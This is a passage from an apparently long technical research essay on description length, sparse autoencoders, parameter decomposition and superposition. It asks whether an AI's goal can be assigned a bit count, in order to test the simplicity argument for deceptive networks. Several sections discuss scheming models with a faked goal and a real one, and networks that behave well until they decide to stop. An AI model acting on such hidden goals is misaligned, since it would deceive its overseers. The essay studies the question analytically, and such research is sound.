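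They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, describing each direction with about four of 2,304 simpler ones. It split an entry for Einstein into science, famous people, German and a few others. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The parts captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they describe the entries incompletely. Still, the entries of a large dictionary are often not basic units. Identifying Einstein takes one index of about 16 bits in the large dictionary but four indices totaling about 45 bits in the small one, so minimizing the code length of activations can favor keeping Einstein as a single entry.

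Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every task. Description length doesn't determine the best size in their data either, because the formula compares dictionaries only at equal error, and theirs differ in error. The dictionaries with 12,288 and 98,304 entries both use 43.9 entries per token on average. The larger one needs three more bits per index, or 132 more per token, and lowers the error from 1.46 to 1.14. The formula can't show whether that improvement justifies the extra bits.

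Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, add a charge for the error itself:

$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + \text{strengths} + \text{what the dictionary missed} + \frac{\text{dictionary}}{N}.$$

The dictionary has $G$ blocks of a few directions each, with $k$ blocks active at a time, and the bits needed to describe it are spread over $N$ tokens. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which ones are active. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions out of 4,096 blocks takes 148 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 takes 449.

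On DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four directions generally gave shorter descriptions than single directions. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima in description length were shallow and that only the general advantage of blocks is reliable. The choice of unit matters a good deal in InceptionV1, an older image model, where ordinary dictionaries use a separate entry for each narrow range of curve orientations, while a single block covers all of them. Fel and colleagues regard the many entries as a product of the method, so counting them wouldn't measure how complicated the network's treatment of curves is.

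Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained autoencoders whose dictionary entries respond to products of activations, under different assumptions about the shape of a feature. The entries differed, but together they picked out the same subspace. The subspace a network uses may therefore be easier to establish than the list of parts inside it, and a description length for one part depends on that list.

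### Equal length, different information

Two dictionaries can also have the same description length and reconstruction error but keep different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict some property of the input. Deshpande trained pairs of GPT-2 autoencoders with 16,384 entries and a target of 32 active. At 7 bits per strength, each autoencoder takes about 672 bits per token. One in each pair was trained only to minimise reconstruction error, and the other was also trained to keep the predictions of linear readouts unchanged. In three pairs with matched error, the additional objective reduced the damage to the readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%.

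The gain wasn't uniform. The second kind of autoencoder did worse on the task of working out that Mary receives the drink, and in a different model, Pythia, it didn't make concepts easier to detect from a few entries. In an artificial dataset, protecting a family of weak features reduced the damage to them by 25%, but Deshpande had to specify the family beforehand. A direction that matters to a network's goal could also be weak. An autoencoder could then drop it with almost no effect on the average error, and a researcher who didn't already know about it would have no reason to protect it.

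### An entry for a goal

Suppose nonetheless that a dictionary has an entry that is active when a network pursues some goal, and that strengthening the entry makes the network pursue the goal harder. In a dictionary of 32,768 entries, the entry's index takes 15 bits, which resembles Carlsmith's fifty-bit pointer. But the 15 bits depend on the size of the dictionary, which a researcher chose, and every index has the same length. An entry for honesty and an entry for gold coins would each take 15 bits, so the formula couldn't be used to show which goal is simpler.

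Under the entropy version, entries take different numbers of bits to send, depending on how often they are active. If the network pursues its goal with the same strength at every token, sending the goal takes no bits, because the friend already knows it is there. The autoencoder wouldn't even need an entry for it, since the constant $b$ could hold the whole direction. If the goal is active at one token in a thousand, sending it takes about ten bits each time. Both numbers would be the same for a goal that was harder to specify.

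The criterion does not measure the weights that act on a goal. A chess program might represent "play for a draw" with one entry, but turning that into moves takes a lot of weights. Many of them would also be used for winning, and some might be used only for drawing, but the entry takes the same number of bits either way. Conversely, a network that copies whatever picture it sees has a very short goal, but it may need 300 entries to represent the picture it is trying to reproduce. At 22 bits each, they take 6,600 bits, although the weights that use them may do little more than compare and copy.

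A dictionary entry that represents a goal also doesn't show whose goal it is. A deceptive network's dictionary could well contain entries for both its faked goal and its real one. Changing the strength of each entry and watching the network's behaviour would help to tell them apart. This test would show that later weights respond to an entry's direction, but not how many bits it takes to describe those weights.

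Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own method. They want a short description of the computation, but the method searches for a short description of the weights in use, and they know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to that aim by counting the bits in an explanation of the model plus the bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model's behaviour.

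A dictionary entry for a goal would still be a useful starting point. It would show on which inputs the network represents the goal and give researchers a direction to look for in the weights. They could then search for the parameter components that read from or write to that direction, and count the bits needed to describe them.

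## Which number counts as a component's description length?

At least three quantities are called description length. Researchers who had found the parameter components that read from or write to the direction of a network's goal would still have to choose which quantity to count before they could say how many bits describe the goal.

Braun and colleagues count usage bits, the bits needed to specify which components are active on one input and how strongly. Storage bits are the bits needed to write down a component's own weights to the precision that matters. Marginal bits are the extra bits needed to describe a component to someone who already has the rest of the network.

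A rank-$r$ component of a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns consists of $r$ output directions with $m$ numbers each and $r$ input directions with $n$ numbers each. At $b$ bits per number, that gives

$$\text{storage bits} \approx r\,(m+n)\,b.$$

This slightly overstates the description length, because doubling an output direction and halving the matching input direction leaves the component unchanged. The excess is negligible for low-rank components.

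### Cheap to use, expensive to store

One of the emoticon subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their language model is an example of a rarely used part. Its two directions contain 3,840 numbers in total. Suppose the network needs it at one token in 100,000, and that an index takes 13.3 bits, a strength 10 bits and each stored number 8 bits. The table compares this subcomponent with the layer 1 query subcomponent that helps several attention heads attend to recent tokens.

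| Subcomponent | Tokens that need it | Usage bits per token, on average | Storage bits | Length of text at which usage bits overtake storage bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to recent tokens | 96.7% | 22.5 | 12,288 | about 550 tokens |
| Emoticons | 0.001% (assumed) | 0.00023 | 30,720 | about 130 million tokens |

The emoticon subcomponent takes almost 100,000 times fewer bits to use but two and a half times as many to store. A goal that a network acted on only in rare circumstances would take similarly few bits to use, however much of the network it took up.

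Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which every input in the training data has its own low-rank component. Each component's weights are chosen so that it alone gives the right output on its input, and it is marked as unneeded on all the others. With a million inputs, naming the component in use takes 20 bits, plus a few for its strength. Storing all million components would take far more bits than storing the network, and they would reveal nothing about how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this lookup table by requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination. An ordinary two-part code would already exclude it, because the code's length includes the bits needed to send the model.

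### What the bit count stands in for

Bushnaq and colleagues aim for a short description of the computation, and they call minimizing the description length of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for this.

Two components with the same rank and frequency of use can differ greatly in how complicated their effects are. One might act only through neurons that stay on, so its effect on the next layer is a simple multiplication. The other might push several neurons back and forth across their zero thresholds, so its effect depends on what other components add to the same neurons. Both have the same usage and storage bits, but the second takes much longer to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their own diagrams of the model's predictions don't explain these effects at the neurons. The diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another, but nobody could calculate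 the model's output from the diagrams alone. A preliminary analysis suggested that subcomponents interact at neurons more simply than they might have, but the researchers say it is far from definitive.

The rank-one limit and the penalty on frequent use are also proxies. The penalty corrects one way rank fails, and Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be others they haven't noticed. They list finding a "principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a subcomponent's computation is as an open problem.

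This gap matters less for the simplicity argument than for interpretability. The simplicity argument is about which networks training tends to produce, and training sets weights, so the argument can be made about weights even if nobody has a short explanation of what they do. It still requires a way to decide how many bits a weight takes.

### How many bits does a weight need?

The value of $b$ in the formula for storage bits can be derived from the data rather than chosen freely, as Hinton and van Camp (1993) showed in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. The simplest way to send a network is to round all its weights to the same fine grid and use a code that gives shorter codewords to weights near zero. They call this a terrible waste of bits, because a network may still predict well when some of its weights are very imprecise.

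They instead give each weight a range of acceptable values, in the form of a bell curve $Q$ centred on the weight's best value. The sender and her friend agree beforehand on a second bell curve, $P$, for the values that weights usually take. The weight then costs

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right] \text{ bits},$$

which is the KL divergence between the two curves. Let $P$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight of 1 costs 6.6 bits if $Q$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 1.2 bits if it has one of 0.5. If any value that $P$ allows will do, $Q$ equals $P$ and the weight costs nothing.

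The sender still has to send an exact number, but she can recover some of the bits. She picks a value at random from $Q$ and sends it to the nearest millionth, which takes about 22 bits for the weight with the narrow range. Once the friend has all the weights and the corrections to the network's predictions, he can reconstruct the training data, repeat the training procedure and work out $Q$. He can then tell which random choice she made. About 15 bits went into that choice, and she could have used them to send him another message, so the net length is 6.6 bits. This is the bits-back argument, which *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces to work by Wallace in 1990. Codes of this kind are called variational codes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that every two-part code is equivalent to a variational code that puts all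 its probability on a single model.

A wider range makes a weight cheaper to send but makes the network's predictions worse, so the corrections get longer. The best width is the one that minimizes the total. Suppose that noise of width $\sigma$ in one of a component's numbers adds $a\sigma^2$ bits to the corrections at each of the $s$ tokens where the network uses the component. Apart from a constant, that number then costs

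$$-\log_2 \sigma + a\,s\,\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. The number of bits needed is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 s$ plus a constant, which is the rule behind Bushnaq and colleagues' frequency penalty.

By that rule, if noise does the same harm in both, the emoticon subcomponent needs about 8.3 fewer bits per number than the query subcomponent. If the query subcomponent needs 12 bits per number, it takes about 18,400 bits to store, and the emoticon subcomponent takes about 14,300. Rarer components take fewer bits to store, but the saving grows only logarithmically with rarity.

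### Sending the labels without the weights

The choice of code can greatly change the number of bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares codes for sending the labels of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits to someone who already has the images.

| Code | Bits |
|---|---|
| No network, $\log_2 10$ bits per label | 199,000 |
| Network at 32 bits per weight | over 8.6 million |
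| Network compressed by pruning and rounding | over 400,000 |
| Variational code | 22,000 to 24,000 |
| Labels in sequence | 4,100 |

For the two networks sent explicitly, the figures count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. Both figures for the variational code come from the paper.

The sequence code, which Blier and Ollivier call prequential, transmits the labels without sending any weights. The sender transmits the first few labels at 3.3 bits each. The sender and receiver then train identical networks on those labels, using the same random choices, and the sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. The network predicts poorly at first, so early labels take more bits than later ones.

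If the friend had the finished network from the beginning, the labels would take fewer bits still. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data. By this measure, the weights of their best MNIST network hold at most 4,100 bits about the labels, although such networks can take millions of bits to write out. This is good evidence that the number of bits needed to store a network at a fixed precision is far larger than the amount it has learned. But because the method never encodes a weight, it doesn't measure how many of the 4,100 bits belong to any one component.

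### Weights that can make up for one another

The rule of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 s$ bits per number assumes that each number matters separately. A model with $d$ such weights, trained on $n$ data points, takes about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, and each weight can be rounded to a grid with spacing of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In neural networks, one weight can often change without harm if others change to compensate, and some weights hardly matter, so Urdshals and colleagues replace $d/2$ with the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which can be much smaller.

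They compare three models with two weights each, at an error tolerance of about one in a million ($2^{-20}$). The model in which both weights matter takes 20 bits, and the model in which one weight has no effect takes 10. The third model takes 5 because its error is even flatter near the best values. Multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight gives 20 bits for all three, so $r(m+n)b$ is best treated as an upper estimate of a component's description length.

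Researchers still have to choose the tolerance. In their main experiments on the Pythia language models, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights until the prediction error rose by 0.5. They chose this value because their curves bend there, and they found similar results at other values. A tolerance of 0.5 would be very loose for a rarely used part. If the network needs the emoticon subcomponent at one token in 100,000, removing it could raise the error by 10 at each of those tokens, but the average error would rise by only 0.0001. The shortest code within the tolerance would leave the subcomponent out, so its description length would be zero. The same would happen to a goal that changed the network's behavior on only a few inputs, even if it changed it drastically.

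Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a way to avoid relying on a single tolerance. A predictor could estimate how much error one would have to accept before dropping each subcomponent, instead of marking it as needed or unneeded. The description length would then be a curve, from short, rough descriptions to long, accurate ones. Nobody has yet built this predictor.

### Bits that two parts share

The bits needed to store each component don't generally add up to the size of the network. The toy model of superposition has a weight matrix with 10 numbers. Its five components, stored as general rank-one matrices, take seven numbers each, or 35 in total. A more efficient code could use the fact that each component has only one nonzero column, but a sensible total still requires some rule for handling what the components have in common.

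The chain rule for description lengths gives the total for two parts, here a goal $G$ and a world model $W$:

$$L(G, W) = L(G) + L(W \mid G) = L(W) + L(G \mid W).$$

$L(G \mid W)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the goal to someone who already has the world model. This equals the goal's marginal bits, and the equality is exact for ideal codes based on one probability distribution over pairs of world models and goals.

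Suppose that the goal alone takes 60 bits, the world model alone takes 1,000, and both together take 1,010. The goal might be to tell the truth, and the world model might already contain the concept of truth, which accounts for most of the goal's 60 bits. If the sender writes the goal first, it costs 60 bits and the world model costs another 950. If she writes the world model first, it costs 1,000 bits and the goal costs only 10, enough to point at the right concept. The total is the same in either order. The parts share

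$$60 + 1{,}000 - 1{,}010 = 50 \text{ bits},$$

and the order determines which of them has to pay for those bits. Blier and Ollivier mention the same kind of difference, $K(y) - K(y \mid x)$, as a measure of how much two objects have in common that uses Kolmogorov complexity and assumes no probabilities.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such joint quantities in 1953, for games in which players win more together than apart. Each part's share, now called its Shapley value, is the number of bits it adds to the description, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts. Here the goal's share is $(60 + 10)/2 = 35$ bits and the world model's is $(1{,}000 + 950)/2 = 975$. The shares add up to 1,010, with the 50 shared bits split equally between the two parts. The lengths of the parts on their own add up to 1,060, which counts the shared bits twice, while their marginal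 bits, 10 and 950, leave the shared bits out.

The Shapley value divides shared bits fairly, but it depends on how the rest of the network is split into components. Suppose a decomposition splits the world model into components of 500 and 550 bits, which both contain the 50 bits about truth and together still take 1,000 bits. The goal now shares those 50 bits with two components, so it gets a third of them. Its Shapley value falls from 35 to about 27 bits, even though neither the goal nor the network has changed. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the number of components depends on the grouping setting $\alpha$, so a goal's Shapley value would depend on it too. With thousands of components there are also far too many orders to try, although one could average over a random sample.

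The goal's marginal bits depend on what counts as the rest of the network, but not on how the world model is divided, because someone who has all the parts of the world model has the whole. Parameter components add up to the trained weights, so anyone who has the trained weights and all but one component can find the last by subtraction, without any more bits. Marginal bits are therefore informative only when they are measured for someone who has the other components but not the trained weights.

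Small marginal description lengths are also hard to measure. For Kolmogorov complexity, the chain rule holds only up to an error that can grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved. In this example, $\log_2 1{,}010$ is about 10, so the error could be as large as the goal's marginal description length.

### The rule that the simplicity argument needs

Hubinger's argument compares the total lengths of networks that differ only in their goals. Since the rest of the network is the same in both, its length cancels:

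$$L(W, G_1) - L(W, G_2) = L(G_1 \mid W) - L(G_2 \mid W).$$

So the argument depends on the difference in marginal bits when the goal is written last. Suppose the intended goal is still to tell the truth and the alternative is to collect gold coins. The coins goal takes 20 bits alone and 8 bits given the world model. The last column is based on the assumption that each extra bit halves a network's chance of emerging.

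| What someone counts | Truth | Gold coins | Gap in bits | Odds in favour of gold coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | 60 | 20 | 40 | a trillion to one |
| Shapley value | 35 | 14 | 21 | two million to one |
| Marginal bits | 10 | 8 | 2 | four to one |
| Whole network | 1,010 | 1,008 | 2 | four to one |

Only the marginal bits agree with the totals. The other two counts include some of the bits that describe the concept of truth, which the gold-coin network needs as well. Carlsmith's objection that both networks have to understand honesty anyway applies to both of those counts. The length of a goal alone would answer a different question, such as how much someone would have to add to a network that knew nothing about the world.

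The equation compares finished networks. If a network settled on its goal early in training, before it had learned the relevant concepts, it could have needed closer to 60 bits than 10 at that point. An argument about the steps of training would therefore need marginal bits relative to the network at that time.

The code also has to match the bias of training. Urdshals and colleagues base their code on the volume of weight space in which the network behaves almost the same way, so one bit fewer means twice the volume. If training finds roughly the networks that a random choice of weights would find, as Mingard and colleagues report, the halving rule holds approximately for this code. It may not hold for 8 bits per number or for an index into a list of components, because those lengths depend on how a researcher chose to write the network down.

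Under the volume code, a weight that matters separately at every one of ten trillion training tokens takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10^{13}$, or 22 bits, to describe. At that rate, Carlsmith's fifty-bit gap between goals corresponds to only two or three weights, where he allowed fifty, and a gap of fifty weights would come to over a thousand bits. Fifty weights, however little capacity they use, could then be decisive if training favours networks that take up more of weight space.

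The cancellation fails if networks with different goals also differ elsewhere, as Carlsmith suspects they do. Suppose the gold-coin network needs five extra bits for working out when to behave well and when to stop. The goals' marginal bits are still 8 and 10, but the networks' totals are now 1,013 and 1,010, so the network that aims to tell the truth is simpler.

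## Does superposition make it impossible to charge complexity to one mechanism?

All these calculations assume that a mechanism has some bits of its own. Superposition gives a reason to doubt this. Mechanisms in a trained network overlap in the same neurons, so they share weights. No weight would then belong to any one mechanism, and neither would any bits, because a network's description length is the length of a description of its weights. Asking how many bits belong to a goal would make no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

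Mechanisms often share weights, but each can still have its own bits. A weight can be a sum of parts that belong to different mechanisms, even if the total alone doesn't reveal the parts.

### Five features and ten numbers

In the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, the features share both dimensions, but each has its own column of two numbers in the weight matrix. Setting a feature's two numbers to zero removes it and leaves the other eight numbers unchanged. At 8 bits per number, each feature takes 16 bits and all five take 80, the same as the whole matrix, so no number is counted twice.

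This division depends on a code that sends the columns separately. Training places the columns at the corners of a regular pentagon, and someone who knew that could send only their shared length, the angle of the first one and the order of the features around the pentagon. That code is shorter, but no part of it describes the third feature alone. Each feature has its own column, but the columns carry information about one another, much as a goal and a world model can both contain the concept of truth. Any regularity among the weights would have this effect, with or without superposition.

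### A hundred functions and three totals

The network that Braun and colleagues trained on 100 functions is a harder case, because its 50 neurons don't receive the 100 inputs separately. A fixed embedding matrix first assigns each input a random direction in the residual stream, a vector of 1,000 numbers. The layer reads from this stream and adds its results back to it. Its input matrix has 50 × 1,000 weights and its output matrix has 1,000 × 50, for a total of 100,000 weights.

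Leaving aside changes that no input can detect, the input weight from stream position $j$ to neuron $n$ is

$$W_{nj} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} a_{ni}\, e_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the $j$th number in input $i$'s direction and $a_{ni}$ is how strongly function $i$ drives the neuron. All 100 functions contribute to every weight, just as the argument against separate bits supposes. But the sum still has parts, and the number of bits in them depends on how someone writes them down.

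| What someone writes down | Numbers | Numbers per function |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's two weight matrices | 100,000 | not separated |
| 100 components, each rank one in both matrices | 210,000 | 2,100 |
| The same components, for someone who already has the embedding | 10,000 | 100 |

The components take more than twice as many numbers as the layer because there are 100 of them in matrices of rank 50. In each matrix, a component needs a direction in the stream (1,000 numbers) and a pattern over the neurons (50 numbers). So 200,000 of the 210,000 numbers are embedding directions, each written out twice. Given the embedding, each function takes only 100 numbers, 50 for how it drives the neurons and 50 for how the neurons drive its output. No two functions share any of these numbers.

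The layer's own total of 100,000 numbers is too high for a different reason. The inputs occupy only 100 of the stream's 1,000 dimensions, and the network reads its outputs along the same 100. Changing the 90,000 numbers for the other 900 dimensions would have no effect.

Adding up separately stored components would therefore give a layer's mechanisms more bits than the layer itself. Superposition causes this overcount, but counting the embedding only once removes it. The embedding has 100,000 numbers, and here each of its directions serves a single function, so we could assign each direction's bits to its function. In a language model, many mechanisms read and write the same direction, so dividing its bits among them requires a rule such as the Shapley value.

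### Does the network really compute 100 functions?

The arithmetic for this layer holds regardless of what the layer computes, but the network may be a poor example of computation in superposition (computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons). Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's apparent success to an unintended feature of its design.

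Computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average squared error of 0.083 for each active input. The trained network's error is about 0.06, which suggested that it shared its neurons among all 100. But the connection around the layer passes the inputs through the embedding and back, and the embedding directions aren't exactly perpendicular. Each output therefore picks up a small amount of the other 99 inputs, and the layer can lower its error by undoing this. Its real task is

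$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the mixing.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the layer with different amounts of mixing. Without mixing, it did no better than the 50-function solution on sparse inputs, and as they added mixing, its error at first fell almost linearly. When they took a layer trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, the error immediately rose to 0.083 or above. So mixing did not merely help training find a solution that would have worked without it. They haven't fully worked out what the layer does, but the finding may explain why Bushnaq and colleagues' method kept the whole output matrix in use on every input, because a layer that undoes mixing has to adjust all 100 outputs whenever any input is active.

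A reply, *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), accepts this analysis and describes a version of the network that does share its neurons. This version has no connection around the layer and is trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose two functions compete for one neuron. The network could get one right and the other wrong by 0.6, or get each wrong by 0.45. The squared errors add up to 0.36 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so training on squares favors getting only one function right. The fourth powers add up to 0.13 and 0.08, so training on fourth powers favors sharing the neuron. The retrained network handled all 100 functions about equally well, and every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried had the same effect.

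In this network, each function strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and slightly inhibits the rest. Each neuron belongs to about a dozen codewords. For every pair of functions with codewords of equal length, when the researchers moved the first function's activations onto the second's codeword, the network output the second function. The output matrix is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix. A pseudoinverse is the standard way to undo a matrix that has no exact inverse.

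Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: the strength of a connection inside a codeword, the strength outside it and the scale of the output. A network built this way has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. There are 15.9 million ways to choose six neurons from 50, so each codeword takes about 24 bits and all 100 take about 2,400 bits. Writing out the 10,000 weights at 8 bits each would take 80,000 bits.

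So each function seems to have about 24 bits of its own. But the researchers replaced the trained codewords with artificial ones, chosen at random and then adjusted to reduce their overlaps, and got 1.12 times the trained loss. Which neurons a function uses is therefore mostly an accident of training. A description of this particular network has to include the codewords, but a short program can generate codewords for an equally good network. The simplicity argument concerns how likely training is to produce a network with a given behaviour, so the relevant description length is that of any equally good network. Under a code based on the volume of weight space, most of those 24 bits disappear.

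The output matrix is also less separable than the input matrix, because each function's row in a pseudoinverse depends on every other function's codeword. Since the codewords overlap little, the row is nearly a copy of the function's own codeword, with a small correction to cancel interference from the others.

### How many functions fit into a given number of bits?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of bits a network's weights need, however the network arranges its neurons. Their main task has $m$ on-or-off inputs and $m'$ outputs. Each output must be on exactly when two particular inputs are on, as a model might need to recognise "Michael" together with "Jordan". The network's design is fixed, so only its weights can encode which pair each output depends on. Different lists of pairs need different weights,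 so if there are $2^B$ possible lists, the weights need at least $B$ bits for almost every list.

With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs. Choosing one takes 18.9 bits, so choosing 1,000 takes about 18,900. At 8 bits per weight, that requires at least 2,370 weights, which would fit in a single 49-by-49 matrix. This count therefore doesn't rule out a layer much narrower than its 1,000 functions, but superposition cannot reduce the 18,900 bits.

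Almost half of the bits specify which output each pair feeds. If the order of the outputs didn't matter, the same 1,000 pairs would take about 10,400 bits. A mechanism's description length thus includes the bits for connecting it to the rest of the network, and Adler and Shavit's limit is weaker when the order doesn't matter.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that one layer can compute the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs with roughly $\sqrt{m}$ neurons, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Such a layer computes about $m^2/2$ functions with on the order of $m$ weights, ignoring logarithms. This doesn't break the limit, because the layer computes every pair and so needs no bits to specify which ones. The information about which pairs the network uses is in the later weights that read them off.

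Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs available in this way. They conclude that finding a concept in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. Similarly, a network can compute more functions than it has neurons or even weights, but the number of functions that somebody had to choose can't exceed the number of bits that record the choice.

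These results have different assumptions, and none of them applies to a trained language model. In the table, $\tilde{O}$ marks an upper bound on growth that ignores logarithmic and constant factors.

| What the network computes | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $m'$ chosen ANDs, lower limit on bits | Ordered outputs; wrong on fewer than half the inputs | At least in proportion to $m' \log m'$ bits |
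| $m'$ chosen ANDs, lower limit on neurons | Also square matrices and a constant number of bits per weight | At least in proportion to $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons |
| $m'$ chosen ANDs, explicit construction | A constant number of active inputs; no errors | At most in proportion to $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ neurons |
| All pairs of $m$ inputs, one layer | At most $s$ active inputs; each AND readable to within $\varepsilon$ | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2)$ neurons |
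| A deep logical circuit with $m$ gates per layer | At most $s$ gates on in each layer; fails on a negligible share of such inputs | $\tilde{O}(m^{2/3}s^2)$ neurons per layer, two layers for each circuit layer |

The first limit holds for any type of network, but the constructions apply more narrowly. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs active at once. All the results also treat features as either on or off, so features that take many values would need separate proofs.

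The number of sparse features that a layer of $n$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $n$, but the layer can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ of these ANDs. An estimate of the complexity of a network's mechanisms based on the number of features in its activations could therefore be wrong by a huge factor.

### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

Parameter decomposition requires the trained weights to be a sum of vectors that each do one job, and a limit on total complexity doesn't guarantee this. Braun and colleagues think weight space is the natural place to look for mechanisms because gradient descent puts them all in one parameter vector. Training builds that vector by adding many small updates, but an update can contribute to several mechanisms and a mechanism can take thousands of updates to form, so the updates needn't correspond to individual mechanisms.

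Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel gave an example in which the right sum exists. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) sets out a way to pack many small networks into one large one, on condition that only a few of them have anything to do on any given input. The first version let errors grow too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects this. In the corrected version, the weight matrix of one layer is

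$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\, w_t\, U_t .$$

$w_t$ is the small network's weight matrix. $U_t$ collects that network's values from the large network's neurons, and $E_t$ copies the results into several neurons of the next layer. The small networks share neurons, but each has its own term.

The number of small networks that fit is limited by weights and not by neurons. If each is $d$ neurons wide, the large network is $D$ wide and at most $z$ are active at once, the limit is about

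$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

again ignoring logarithms. With $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 4$ and $z = 2$, that comes to about 15,600 small networks, where giving each one its own neurons would allow 250. The 15,600 have 250,000 weights per layer between them, and the large network has a million. Bushnaq and Mendel sum this up as "no superposition in parameter space": a network can have more features than dimensions, but it can't carry out more separate operations than it has weights.

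Bushnaq and Mendel add that the large network's shortest description can't be shorter than the small networks' shortest descriptions added together. That is true only if the small networks have nothing in common. If two of them contain the same lookup table, the large network's description needs to include it only once. The sequel acknowledges a related gap. Its result may fail when one small network uses another's output, and the description then has to include the connections. A goal would almost certainly be connected to many other parts of the network.

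The limit is also higher than what anyone has built. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes hand-written weights that implement many small rotations at once. The construction worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below 0.004, so the small networks together had less than 0.4% as many weights as the large network. For the small networks to also have more neurons in total than the large network, the large network must be over 250 times as wide as each small one. The author reports that networks small enough to run on a laptop left little room for superposition.

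So additive mechanisms can be constructed, but training may not build them the same way. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies small networks trained to compute ANDs, observes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights to protect neurons from irrelevant inputs, while the trained networks it describes have dense circuits. A dense circuit may still have one term per function, but the constructions don't guarantee it.

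### Who pays for interference?

Some weights in these constructions serve only to stop mechanisms from interfering with one another. In the corrected packing scheme, the active small networks leak a little into the inactive ones. The inactive networks' weights are still present in the next layer, where they pass the leak back to the active ones as noise. This noise grows with the square root of the total number of small networks, active or not, so ten times as many networks make it about three times as large. Adding a mechanism therefore increases the noise in every other mechanism, even on inputs that never use the new one.

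The construction controls the noise partly by redundancy. It copies each neuron of the small network into $S$ neurons of the large one, so each of the small network's weights appears in $S^2$ places. With $S = 5$, a small network with 16 weights per layer occupies 400 weights per layer of the large one. Counting all 400 would overstate the small network's description length by a factor of 25, since a short rule generates the copies. The amount of copying depends on how many mechanisms are active together, so it isn't a property of the mechanism being copied.

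Hänni and colleagues instead follow every layer that computes something with one that only cleans up noise. Half the layers of their deep network therefore belong to no particular mechanism. They cite weak evidence that real models do something similar. GPT-2's output hardly changes after a small perturbation to its activations, as if the later layers were correcting the error. Interference also makes the network trained on fourth powers less accurate. It outputs slightly less than the correct value for every function, because weaker signals leak less into the outputs that should be zero.

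A researcher could divide the bits needed for noise control equally among the mechanisms, or assign each mechanism the bits for the extra noise control it requires. The second rule is closer to marginal bits, but its result depends on how crowded the network already is. Adding the same mechanism would take many more bits for noise control in a nearly full layer than in a nearly empty one.

Interference also complicates the test that decides which components an input needs. Suppose that 400 unneeded components each add 0.01 to or subtract 0.01 from the input to a neuron that fires only when the total reaches 0.5. With all 400 present, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.2 in size. Random masks usually make it smaller. An adversary who removes the 200 or so negative contributions and keeps the rest raises the total to about 2, and the neuron fires. This changes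 the output even though no single component does anything that the input requires.

A decomposition trained against such an adversary would have to mark many of the 400 as needed. At 13.3 bits per index, that could add as many as 5,300 bits to the description of one token. Making the adversary share its masks across texts, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, limits the problem. Limiting it seems right for measuring complexity, because the components aren't computing anything for that token. But the network depends on their staying balanced, and a decomposition that ignores this leaves out a real property of the weights.

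*The Ball and the Box* (2026) draws the same distinction for computation in superposition generally. Its guarantees hold on average over inputs chosen without regard to the network's feature directions, and an adversary who knows those directions can break them. Even without an adversary, a layer can fail on most inputs while its expected error, averaged over all the functions it computes, is below $10^{-21}$. So anyone who claims that a network's unneeded mechanisms are negligible should say whether they mean on average, on nearly every input, or under the worst choice of what to remove.

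### Training networks that share less

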